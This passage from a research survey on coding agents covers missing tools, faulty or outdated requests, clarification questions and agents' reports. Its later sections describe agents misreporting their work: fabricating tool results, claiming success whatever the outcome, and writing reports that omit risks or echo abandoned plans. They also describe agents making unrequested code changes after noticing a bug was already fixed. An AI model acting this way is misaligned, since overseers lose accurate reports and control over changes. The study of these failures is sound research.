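So far, the task has appeared to require the missing tool or permission, but a tool can also be useful without being required. As with a piece of code, its value is the difference between the success rates with and without it. An agent that lacks a required tool cannot succeed, and trying usually ends in an error, but an agent that lacks a merely useful one can finish the task and never learn what it missed. On the login task, suppose the company has a tool that searches the server's records and lists every client that has refreshed a token in the past month. It would reveal both the reporting job and the payment kiosks. An agent without it could still edit the service, pass the visible tests and submit the change, without encountering any failure that suggested such a tool might exist.

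FeasiGen and ImpasseBench do not test whether agents identify a need for tools like this. The nearest experiment is in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where an agent with only shell commands could write its own tools as scripts. On one OpenLibrary task, the agent wrote a script that displayed library records from a specialised file format in readable form. The need for this script became clear only after the agent had begun to investigate the problem.

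Xia and colleagues compared three versions of the agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first version's instructions didn't mention making tools, and it solved 62% of the tasks. The second was told at the start that it could make tools. It wrote about three per task but solved only 64%. The third got the same instructions, and the harness also prompted it after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. It solved 76%, though it wrote hardly any more tools than the second version. The researchers believe the repeated prompt led to tools better suited to each problem.

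The final gain is six tasks out of 50, so some of it could be due to chance. On all 500 tasks, the full method solved 3 to 5 percentage points more than the same basic agent did in published results, across four models. The method lowered the score of the weakest model tested, GPT-5-Nano, from 44% to 14% on the 50 tasks, and the model often got stuck in a loop. Considering a new tool at every step seems to help only if the model can identify when one is worth making.

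Newer models often write such scripts when they have somewhere to save them. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote at least one in 84.8% of a set of computer-use tasks and ran about a quarter of its 776 scripts more than once. But a script can only do what the agent already has the means to do. Writing a program to search the repository is different from recognising that the server's records would help and asking a developer for access.

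Agents also leave useful-looking tools unused, which is sometimes good judgement. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) let three agents run a faulty program or step through it in a debugger, which pauses the code so that its values can be inspected. The agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on programs that the researchers had rewritten to look unfamiliar. When encouraged to gather evidence with these tools, they used the debugger far more, but their accuracy improved by no more than 0.6 points. The programs were short, and the agents found at least 96.7% of the faults from the code alone, so a debugger could add little.

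In larger repositories, it is less clear that agents are right not to use everything they have. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents with a tool that maps the connections in a codebase. They used it in 74% to 97.5% of tasks, but mostly to read code and find names. At most 7.15% of their queries looked up what calls a function, what it calls or what a change would affect, although these are the queries most likely to lead from the login service to other code that depends on it. The figures do not measure how often such a query would have changed the result, so the agents may have lost little by not making more of them. However, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) identifies a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model sometimes fails to call a tool it has judged necessary.

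Some companies ask agents what they lack. In *Asking the test authoring agent what tools it wanted* (2026), a developer at the software-testing company mabl describes having an agent review its own tools and report what was redundant or missing. The answers shaped the next version, which the developer considers much more capable. PostHog's *MCP missing capability reports* documents a feature that collects such requests during ordinary use. The feature adds an extra tool to servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that an agent can report when it could not find a suitable one.

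A company can use these reports to decide what to build, but a plausible request is not evidence that the tool would have changed an outcome. Agents also tend to make requests after running into difficulty, and an agent that lacks a useful tool may never run into any.

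## Does an agent notice a fault in the request?

An agent with every tool it needs can still do the wrong work because the request is faulty. "Make refresh tokens single-use", for instance, does not specify what should happen when somebody reuses a cancelled token. The request could also be out of date. If a colleague made the tokens single-use last week and nobody closed the ticket, the agent should leave the code alone. Unlike an unreachable database, these faults produce no error message, so the agent can write a change that runs and passes its own tests without learning that it was unwanted.

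### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of whether agents notice omissions. GPT-4o rewrote the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries that kept the technical terms but dropped much of the detail, particularly code snippets and error messages. Agents running on six models worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user, answering only from the full issue and a list of the files that needed changing.

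The prompt required the agents to ask questions, so they did not have to decide whether to. Asking raised success rates by up to 74% relative to working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The simulated user was more helpful than many real users, because it knew which files to change and people who report bugs often don't. However, agents asked for file locations in only 9% to 31% of tasks, depending on the model.

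A separate experiment let the agents decide whether to ask questions. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, with instructions that encouraged questions to varying degrees. The neutral version allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest described them as critical to success.

| Model | Asked about summaries, neutral | Asked about full issues, neutral | Asked about summaries, strong | Asked about full issues, strong |
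|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Instructions that encouraged questions made Llama ask about almost everything, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen never asked, and DeepSeek asked less when the instructions encouraged questions more strongly. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better both at asking when something was missing and at not asking needlessly.

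These models are now old, and the test could overstate or understate how well an agent notices a fault. The summaries were visibly less detailed than the full issues, so an agent could have scored well by asking whenever a request was brief. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions in the first three turns, which penalises an agent that reads the code before deciding what to ask.

### What people leave out

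Benchmark issues are much more complete than the requests agents usually get. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents and found that 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests and tested seven models on them. The agents could not ask questions, so the results measure how much the missing details reduced success, not whether agents noticed the omissions. Success rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. The agents took only 1.8% more steps, which suggests they did little extra investigation to compensate.

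A description of the desired behaviour was the most valuable addition to a bug report. Removing it lowered performance by about 8 points, while reproduction steps and details of the user's environment made no measurable difference. Casual wording had no consistent effect. A developer who writes "this crashes on empty input" would do better to add what should happen instead than to polish the report.

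In *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), the evidence points to a different priority. The researchers studied 112 SWE-bench issues that expert reviewers had marked as seriously incomplete, and sorted the gaps into six kinds:

- error information, such as the message that appears when the program crashes
- expected behaviour
- implementation details, such as which approach to take
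- external references, such as a linked document the agent cannot open
- steps to reproduce the problem
- software versions and settings

When researchers removed one to three of six kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The kind most often missing was absent from 65% of the issues, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this was error information or expected behaviour. Error information had the strongest association with success, but the differences among the six kinds were within statistical uncertainty.

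This does not really contradict the finding about desired behaviour. The requests in RealSWE always described the observed failure, so that experiment never tested what happens when the description is missing. Including it may also be one reason success rates fell less in RealSWE.

In *Asking What Matters*, a separate model was told to write questions before the agent started, so the agent did not decide whether to ask. GPT-5 answered the questions from the full issue. Some questions were useless because no user could answer them. A user can usually say which URL appears in an error message, but not which internal error-handling logic failed, which is the agent's job to find out. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model to ask for information that was both useful and available. Its questions led to results that matched those from GPT-5's questions, and it asked an average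 of 3.0 per issue instead of 5.1. Beyond a certain number, extra questions stopped helping and sometimes lowered success.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may not be able to see an omission until it has read some code. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks around such gaps for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Half come from SWE-bench Pro and half involve database queries. Each task has three to five "blockers", which may be missing values, ambiguous requirements or contradictory instructions. One task requires a parser to fall back on a particular value when parsing fails but never specifies the value.

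Here the agent alone decides whether to ask. It can use a tool to question a simulated person, who gives the answer if the question targets one of the blockers and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The results below are for the software engineering tasks, and a pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved by asking | Questions on target |
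|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The pass rate falls so sharply partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that resolved each blocker 80% of the time, independently of the others, would resolve all four in a typical task only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The share of blockers resolved better measures how often agents ask what they should, and even the best model missed nearly two-thirds of the blockers. The precision figures may be somewhat too low, since a sensible question about something outside the list of blockers counts as irrelevant.

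Reading the task description alone was not enough to find most of the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it could not. Losing that access affected contradictions least, because the request often contained both conflicting statements.

Agents that noticed a gap did not always ask about it. In 45% of its failures in one category, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models rarely recognised that they were stuck and tended to proceed on mistaken beliefs. A language model classified these failures, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

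Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. After training, it asked better questions and succeeded more often on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software engineering, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of common omissions. Each test set had only 30 tasks.

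### Stopping before the requirements are complete

An agent that does ask questions must also decide when it has enough information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on paid jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The agent starts with an incomplete request for new software, questions a simulated client, and then builds the software without further help. Its instructions are to clarify the requirements, but it chooses what to ask and when to stop.

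GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore made up more than half of the drop caused by the missing requirements for both models. But across nine models, agents typically ended the conversation when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. They could infer some of the remaining requirements from the files, so the undisclosed share overstates what they didn't know. The gap between 49% and 75% is better evidence that Luna stopped asking too soon.

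When Li and colleagues also let the two models keep asking questions while writing the code, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

In HiL-Bench, by contrast, agents could find most of the gaps only after they started exploring. The two results are compatible if an agent explores first, asks next, and edits last. Agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the files before asking, and the Claude Sonnet models in Ambig-SWE tended to work in this order without being told to. The Sonnet models asked about four questions per task, mostly about things they could not learn from the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task, including some it could have answered by reading the code. SWE-Clar covers only new software, so whether this order is also best for changes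 to a large existing codebase remains untested.

### Separating a vague request from a hard task

An agent may have low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and asking the developer helps only in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give two separate ratings from 0 to 1 at each step, one for confidence in their next action and one for uncertainty about the request. They were told to ask a question whenever uncertainty about the request reached 0.5, so they judged how vague the request was, but a fixed threshold determined when they should ask.

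The tests involved online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation, not code. Half the requests lacked a detail such as a colour or a location. Averaged over five models, the F1 score for asking at the right times was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence rating. But the models differed greatly. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the vague requests and GPT-5.1 on 11%.

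Average task success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents devoting reasoning to the extra ratings, but it is small enough that chance could also explain it. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues draw a similar distinction, for agents that call tools, between what the user wants and what the model predicts.

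Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, avoid relying on the agent's stated doubt. Their method asks whether the answer to a question would change what the program does:

1. A model proposes questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
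4. It runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question if the two groups reliably produce different outputs.

The model then asks the remaining questions one at a time and stops once the user's replies make the rest unnecessary. For the login service, "Should reusing a cancelled token sign the user out everywhere?" would be kept because the two answers lead to different behaviour, while "Should cancelled tokens have their own table?" would probably be dropped.

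On small programming problems, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the necessary questions when it decided for itself whether to ask, and 59% of the questions it asked were necessary. The method raised the first figure to 37% but lowered the second to 50%. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses a separate agent to judge when the coding agent should ask. In tests by Fang and colleagues, this approach raised the first figure to only 20% and lowered the second to 34%.

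Applying CONTRA to a large codebase would be harder. Generating six versions of a whole change takes far more compute than generating six short programs, and the test inputs must include a case where the versions behave differently. For example, two versions of the login service behave identically until somebody reuses a cancelled token.

### When the bug is already fixed

Requests can also describe a problem that no longer exists. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench to test this, using 200 SWE-bench Verified issues. The researchers applied the correct fix before the agent started and made it the latest commit. The agent should then abstain, meaning leave the code as it is, though it could still edit tests and documentation without penalty.

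Five models in four harnesses made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues call this tendency "action bias". They then compared four prompts on two of the models.

| Instructions in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text alone (default) | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the codebase to address the issue | 36.5% | 56.5% |
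| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 88.5% | 80.5% |

The last two prompts both start with an attempt to reproduce the bug, which should reveal that it is gone. Yet GPT-5.4 mini abstained less often when told to reproduce the bug and then fix it than when given only the issue text. The improvement came from permission to finish without a fix, which did not noticeably reduce either model's success on bugs that still existed.

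The records of Claude's runs help show whether it failed to notice that the bug was already fixed, or noticed and changed the code anyway. When Claude was given only the issue text and made needless changes, it had recognised in only about a quarter of those runs that the bug was fixed, so most of these errors began with a failure to notice. When the prompt told it to reproduce the bug and fix it, Claude recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. In at least 14% of all runs with this prompt, it therefore changed the code despite knowing the bug was gone. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's classification of the runs, which agreed only moderately well with human labels.

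More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini abstain. Its abstention rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest effort setting to 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding a test that confirmed the fix raised the rate from 60.5% to 70.0%, but three in ten runs still ended in needless changes.

FixedBench counts any change to executable code as a failure, though some changes may have been harmless or useful. In 87% of Claude's failed runs with the default prompt, the agent fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one. A developer might welcome some of those fixes but would still have to review unrequested code.

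### When the bug is only partly fixed

An agent that leaves code alone too readily will miss bugs. Gloaguen and colleagues tested for this on 150 issues. For each issue, they first applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to the code. The patch left the bug in place, so the agent still needed to fix it.

| Share of runs in which the agent left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini, issue text alone | GPT-5.4 mini, with permission to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.6, issue text alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with permission to abstain |
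|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fully fixed (abstaining is right) | 60.5% | 88.5% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Bug partly fixed (abstaining is wrong) | 77.3% | 93.6% | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The prompt that worked best on fixed bugs made both agents worse at repairing unfixed ones. Even without that prompt, given only the issue text, both left the code unchanged slightly more often when the bug remained than when it was gone. This doesn't prove that agents do worse than chance, because the fixed and partly fixed bugs come from different sets of issues, and the partly fixed ones are probably harder. The results do suggest that permission to abstain mostly made the agents more willing to stop, without making them better at telling a working fix from a faulty one.

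The agents also solved fewer issues when they started from the faulty patch than when they started from the original code. GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 24.4% to 5.3%, and Claude's fell from 27.3% to 8.7%. Kaddour's estimators also tended to trust patches that looked reasonable.

Agents that checked the project's history were more likely to abstain correctly when the bug was fully fixed. Checking the history could mislead them when the fix is only partial, because a recent change labelled as a fix shows only that somebody attempted one. Suppose a colleague's change to the login service cancels a refresh token after use but still lets two simultaneous requests succeed. The history would make the ticket look finished, and a single ordinary test would pass. The agent would have to test simultaneous requests to discover the remaining fault.

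### When an assumption is better than a question

Even a good question takes up a developer's time. An agent should ask when the expected cost of guessing is greater than the cost of asking:

p × a × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's assumption is wrong, a is the probability that the person can supply the right answer, L is the loss from proceeding on a wrong assumption, and c is the loss from asking the question.

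*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research finding that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. These figures are for on-screen interruptions in general. A question that waits until the developer is free should be less disruptive, though the agent's work may stall in the meantime.

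Suppose a question about the login change costs 15 minutes and the developer is sure to know the answer. With invented but plausible figures, the choice might look like this:

| Question | Chance the assumption is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost of assuming | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should the new database column be called? | 30% | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Assume |
| Should reuse of a cancelled token sign the user out everywhere? | 50% | 2 hours | 60 minutes | Ask |
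| Does any client resend requests with the old token? | 5% | 40 hours | 120 minutes | Ask |

The agent's assumption about the payment kiosks is the least likely to be wrong, but a mistake there would do the most damage. If this developer had only a 10% chance of knowing about the kiosks, the expected benefit of asking them would drop to 12 minutes, and the agent would do better to ask the login team.

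An agent can also reduce the time lost to a wrong assumption. If it clearly states its assumption that reusing a token signs the user out everywhere, the developer might correct this during review, before release. That could cut the time lost to a mistake from two hours to 20 minutes, and the expected loss from assuming to 10 minutes, which is less than the time lost to a question. Combining questions also helps, because three questions in one message interrupt the developer only once.

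An agent that asks no questions may still take up the developer's attention. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and step in when necessary. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. 51% had stepped in because it changed more than they requested. Asking a question at the start might have prevented some of these interruptions.

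The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. If the agent believed that its assumption about signing users out had a 5% chance of being wrong instead of 50%, it would calculate an expected loss of 6 minutes and go ahead without asking.

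## Why do models misjudge what they lack?

Researchers and developers have offered four explanations for why coding agents misjudge what they lack. All four could be partly right, but they imply different remedies. They also differ in how much evidence they have from experiments that change only the suspected cause.

| Explanation | What should help if it is right | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|
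| Training rewards finished patches and seldom rewards stopping | Rewarding agents for stopping or asking | Yes, in small models |
| Stored knowledge fills the gap with something plausible | Making the gap harder to fill from memory | Yes for what agents write, no for whether they notice the gap |
| Code errors produce feedback and broken business rules do not | Error messages for broken rules | Some from bug fixing, none from business rules |
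| The assistant role favours starting at once | A role that includes learning the project first | Only indirect |

### Training that rewards finishing

Coding models are trained partly through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward is usually given for patches that pass a task's tests. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the needless edits in FixedBench to this stage of training, because most of the training tasks require a change. Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence they saw in ImpasseBench to training models to complete tasks. A model that is never rewarded for leaving code alone or asking for help has little opportunity to learn when to do either.

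Neither team trained a model, so their evidence is indirect. In both experiments, agents recognised the situation, or collected the evidence for it, about as often with or without instructions that made stopping acceptable, but they stopped more often with those instructions. The decision to stop therefore depends on what the agent treats as success. The experiments do not show where the agent's default idea of success came from.

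A comparison of model families points more directly to training. Cheng and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 on tasks whose required tools they had removed. The largest Qwen model wrongly continued with the task less often than the smaller ones, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama wrongly continued more often than the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama was also less likely to refuse outright and more likely to offer partial answers. Size alone cannot explain these opposite trends. The researchers suspect that Llama's training rewarded engagement over refusal, though the families also differ in other ways.

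The causal evidence comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on synthetic tasks where every request came with the tools it needed, then asked the model to use 296 tools it did not have. Before training, the model claimed to use the missing tool or made up a result in 34.8% of cases, once giving a restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". After training, it did so in 90.2% of cases.

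Training in the opposite direction partly reversed this. The researchers showed the trained model pairs of responses and taught it to prefer those that reported a missing tool or used an available one. The rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. A rule in the prompt against using unlisted tools lowered the rate only to 87.5%. In HiL-Bench, rewarding a Qwen model for useful questions led it to ask better ones.

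Rewards can therefore make a small model better or worse at responding to a gap. It is harder to establish whether rewards explain the behaviour of commercial coding agents, because companies publish little about how they train these agents.

### Plausible substitutes

A model can also fill a gap from stored knowledge, leaving no sign that anything was missing. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The agent chose Apple. When the user later specified Zeta Corp, the agent added it but left Apple on the list. A version trained to take its uncertainty into account asked for the name instead.

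If substitution is the cause, agents' errors should resemble things they saw in training. This happened in the experiment that renamed parts of Pydantic, where agents often wrote the library's original names instead of the new ones. A substitute can also hide what the agent lacked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimator's confidence that the agent knew a Chromium identifier was low at first but rose once the patch contained a plausible one.

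But substitution cannot be the whole explanation. When researchers withheld secret numbers, the models had no familiar value to substitute, and a file that other files needed was plainly missing. GPT-5 still carried on in all eight trials. Substitution better explains what an agent writes in place of a missing fact than why the agent keeps writing. A direct test would compare how often agents mention two equally visible gaps, one with a familiar answer and one without.

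### Mistakes that produce no error message

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, propose that coding agents become overconfident because they get immediate feedback on some mistakes but not on others. For example, if an agent editing the login service misspells a function name, the tests fail within seconds and point to the line. But if it breaks the agreement about the payment kiosks, its tests pass, and the failures appear after release on another company's machines.

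Agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write and run code to complete 20 business tasks for a fictional company set up in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. In one task, two customers, each with a deadline and a budget, ordered a total of 70 chairs, and the agent had to keep a 25% profit margin while spending as little as possible on supplies. A separate program then checked the company's database to see whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best plan, linked the records correctly and followed company policy.

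Claude scored above 80% on ten easy tasks but did much worse as the researchers added constraints. Some failures were ordinary planning mistakes, such as a workable plan that cost too much. In others, the code did not match the business rule. For example, one policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in vendors' names. A name is poor evidence of where a company is based, but the code ran normally.

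In another task, the agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge and searched for a fridge location, which did not exist. The empty result could have corrected this assumption, but the agent concluded that somebody had already discarded the boards. They were in the warehouse with all the others. In a third case, it split up an employee's holiday despite a rule that days off must be consecutive. The agent almost always reported success, whatever the outcome.

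Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this. Coding tasks provide constant feedback about whether code runs, so a model may learn to treat code that runs as a finished job. This explanation fits their observations, but they did not test it. The harder tasks also gave the agent more to keep track of, which could be another cause. One could test the explanation by making the software print an error whenever the agent broke a business rule, then measuring whether false reports of success became less common.

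Experiments on ordinary programming come closer to such a test. In a harder version of FixedBench, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the project's history and left the agent to install the packages it needed to run tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then correctly left already fixed code alone in 50.0% of cases, down from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 52.5%, down from 60.5%. Readily available evidence therefore affects agents' decisions. But when the agents were told to reproduce the bug and report if it was gone, their rates in the harder version rose to 72.9% and 85.0% respectively, which suggests that they could often obtain the evidence themselves but did not always look for it.

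Cuadron and Gupta also found that telling an agent that something was wrong recovered part of the loss on chains of requests. But in ImpasseBench, agents received explicit errors and still used up their whole budget in a third of the runs that needed outside help.

### Starting before learning the project

Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, attributes the problem to the role models play. A helpful assistant must first follow the user's instructions, whereas a senior engineer also works out what the project needs beyond what was asked for. Yang gives the example of a request for a command-line calculator. A developer who wanted a short script would be baffled to also get an automated test suite and a crash-reporting system, but releasing the program to users without automated tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, so the agent has to infer the kind of project from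 its context.

Yang considers three remedies. Developers could write down the surrounding context, but they would have to repeat this for every project. They could instead teach the model how to gather context, though it might need to talk to people to get all of it. Or models could keep learning on the job, as new employees do, but that would require solving continual learning. Even a capable model might not behave like a senior engineer unless its users wanted it to.

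The essay is an argument without data, and the assistant role is hard to separate from the training that instils it. But if the role matters, agents should tend to accept what a user tells them when they lack the evidence to check it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an experiment close to this. The researchers withheld a record that agents needed, and in one condition the requester said the record had already passed a check. Agents responded more to that claim than to the absence of the record alone. The requester may have checked, so some deference is reasonable, and the result supports Yang's argument only indirectly.

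An instruction may not be enough to change the role a model takes. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, even when its prompt described questions as critical to success. A more direct test would give the same model the role of an assistant in some runs and of a newly hired engineer in others, then compare how much it learned before its first edit.

### Does more reasoning help?

If agents overlooked gaps because they answered too hastily, letting them reason for longer should help. Three studies reached different conclusions about this.

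| Study | What the researchers varied | What was missing | Told to check for it? | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Training with or without a written reasoning step | A tool | No | Invention rate of 90.2% instead of 41.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reasoning mode on or off | A tool | Yes | Wrong continuation down 14.6 points in two models, up 4.7 in a third |
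| Gloaguen and colleagues | Four levels of reasoning effort | The reported bug | No | Correct abstention of 65.8% instead of 61.5%, within chance |

Yin and colleagues trained two versions of the same model with the same data, reward and settings, but required only one to write out its reasoning before calling a tool. That version invented tools far more often. They conclude that the increase is more closely associated with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version that reasoned also learned more from the training, scoring 0.45 on the tool tasks against 0.28 for the other, so it may have invented some tools because it had learned the habit of calling tools more thoroughly.

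Practice with tools cannot be the only cause, because training the model on school mathematics problems also made it invent tools more often. Those problems always have an answer, so this training also never rewarded the model for saying that it could not answer. The effect is smaller in large models. The reasoning version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 invented a missing tool in 4.4% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version.

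Different instructions may explain much of the disagreement between Yin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues. When Yin and colleagues gave a model no tools, its only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", and the user's request named a tool as if it existed. Cheng and colleagues told their models to check the tools first, so the models could focus their reasoning on that check.

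Even with those instructions, reasoning did not help every model. The largest Qwen3.5 model wrongly continued in 44.7% of cases with reasoning and 40.0% without it, although the paper's introduction describes the improvement from reasoning as consistent. With reasoning on, the model tended to suggest outside services to the user rather than reply with the required "STOP". Such replies did not count as stopping, though a user might take them as a sign that the model had noticed the missing tool.

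FixedBench poses a different problem because a model can see that a tool is missing by reading the list of tools, but it usually has to run the program or search the project's history to find out that a bug is gone. More reasoning helps only if it leads the agent to run these checks. The experiment also used one model and varied only how much it reasoned.

Reasoning can help when the required tools are present. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models correctly judge that they need a tool with whether they then call it. For one 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, correct judgements followed by wrong actions were 42.58 percentage points more common than wrong judgements followed by correct actions. For its reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points.

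One possible explanation for all these results is that reasoning helps a model pursue whatever the task appears to require. This would help when the task includes checking for gaps and hurt when the task appears to require a tool that is missing. To test this, researchers would have to turn reasoning on and off both with and without an instruction to check for gaps, which none of the three studies in the table did.

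### Knowing without acting

An agent that doesn't mention a gap may not have recognised it, may have recognised it and carried on, or may have left it out of its report. In FixedBench, some agents recognised that the bug was already fixed but edited the code anyway.

Some models keep acting even when the task description is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description with a meaningless placeholder in situations taken from the middle of text-based games and online shopping tasks. The agents sometimes noted that the description was missing but chose a next action anyway, and sometimes acted without mentioning it. They could still see their earlier actions, so they may simply have continued the pattern.

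### What agents leave out of their reports

Agents also leave some gaps out of their reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, the researchers posed questions about the agent's work, including its failures, decisions and unresolved risks. A copy of the agent answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A fresh model that read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, but one that read only the agent's reports answered 52.0%. A model that read everything displayed in the terminal answered 73.6%.

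On one Django task, the agent found that changing a password could cause a server error for some users when they next visited from another device, but its reports did not convey this. Reports left out information even when the work succeeded. After 30 fixes that passed hidden tests, the share of questions answered correctly was 34.8 percentage points lower using the reports than using the full record.

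Length explains only part of the loss. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same length, readers' scores rose by about eight points. Human annotators found that more than half of the missing information was about events the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding a bare mention of such an event made no detectable difference to scores, but adding the supporting evidence raised them by about 19 points over the mention alone.

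A supervisor does not need every detail, but the gap was still 36 points on questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervision. The 37 tasks were not a random sample. One model wrote and answered the questions and did much of the grading, though a separate check with DeepSeek found a similar gap. The experiment shows that agents fail to pass on problems they have encountered, but it does not test whether they can name facts they never had, because every question concerned something in the agent's own record.

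*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 ordinary sessions between developers and coding agents. The agents' final reports referred to 9.4% of their actions, and a model reading only a report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. The 9.4% figure may understate what the reports covered, because the study matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A four-claim report on a 59-action session could therefore be credited with at most 7% of the actions, even if one claim truthfully summarised twenty edits.

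They also found that when agents followed their stated plans, they accurately reported the sequence of their actions. The further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. The reports could therefore mislead developers most when agents departed from their plans.

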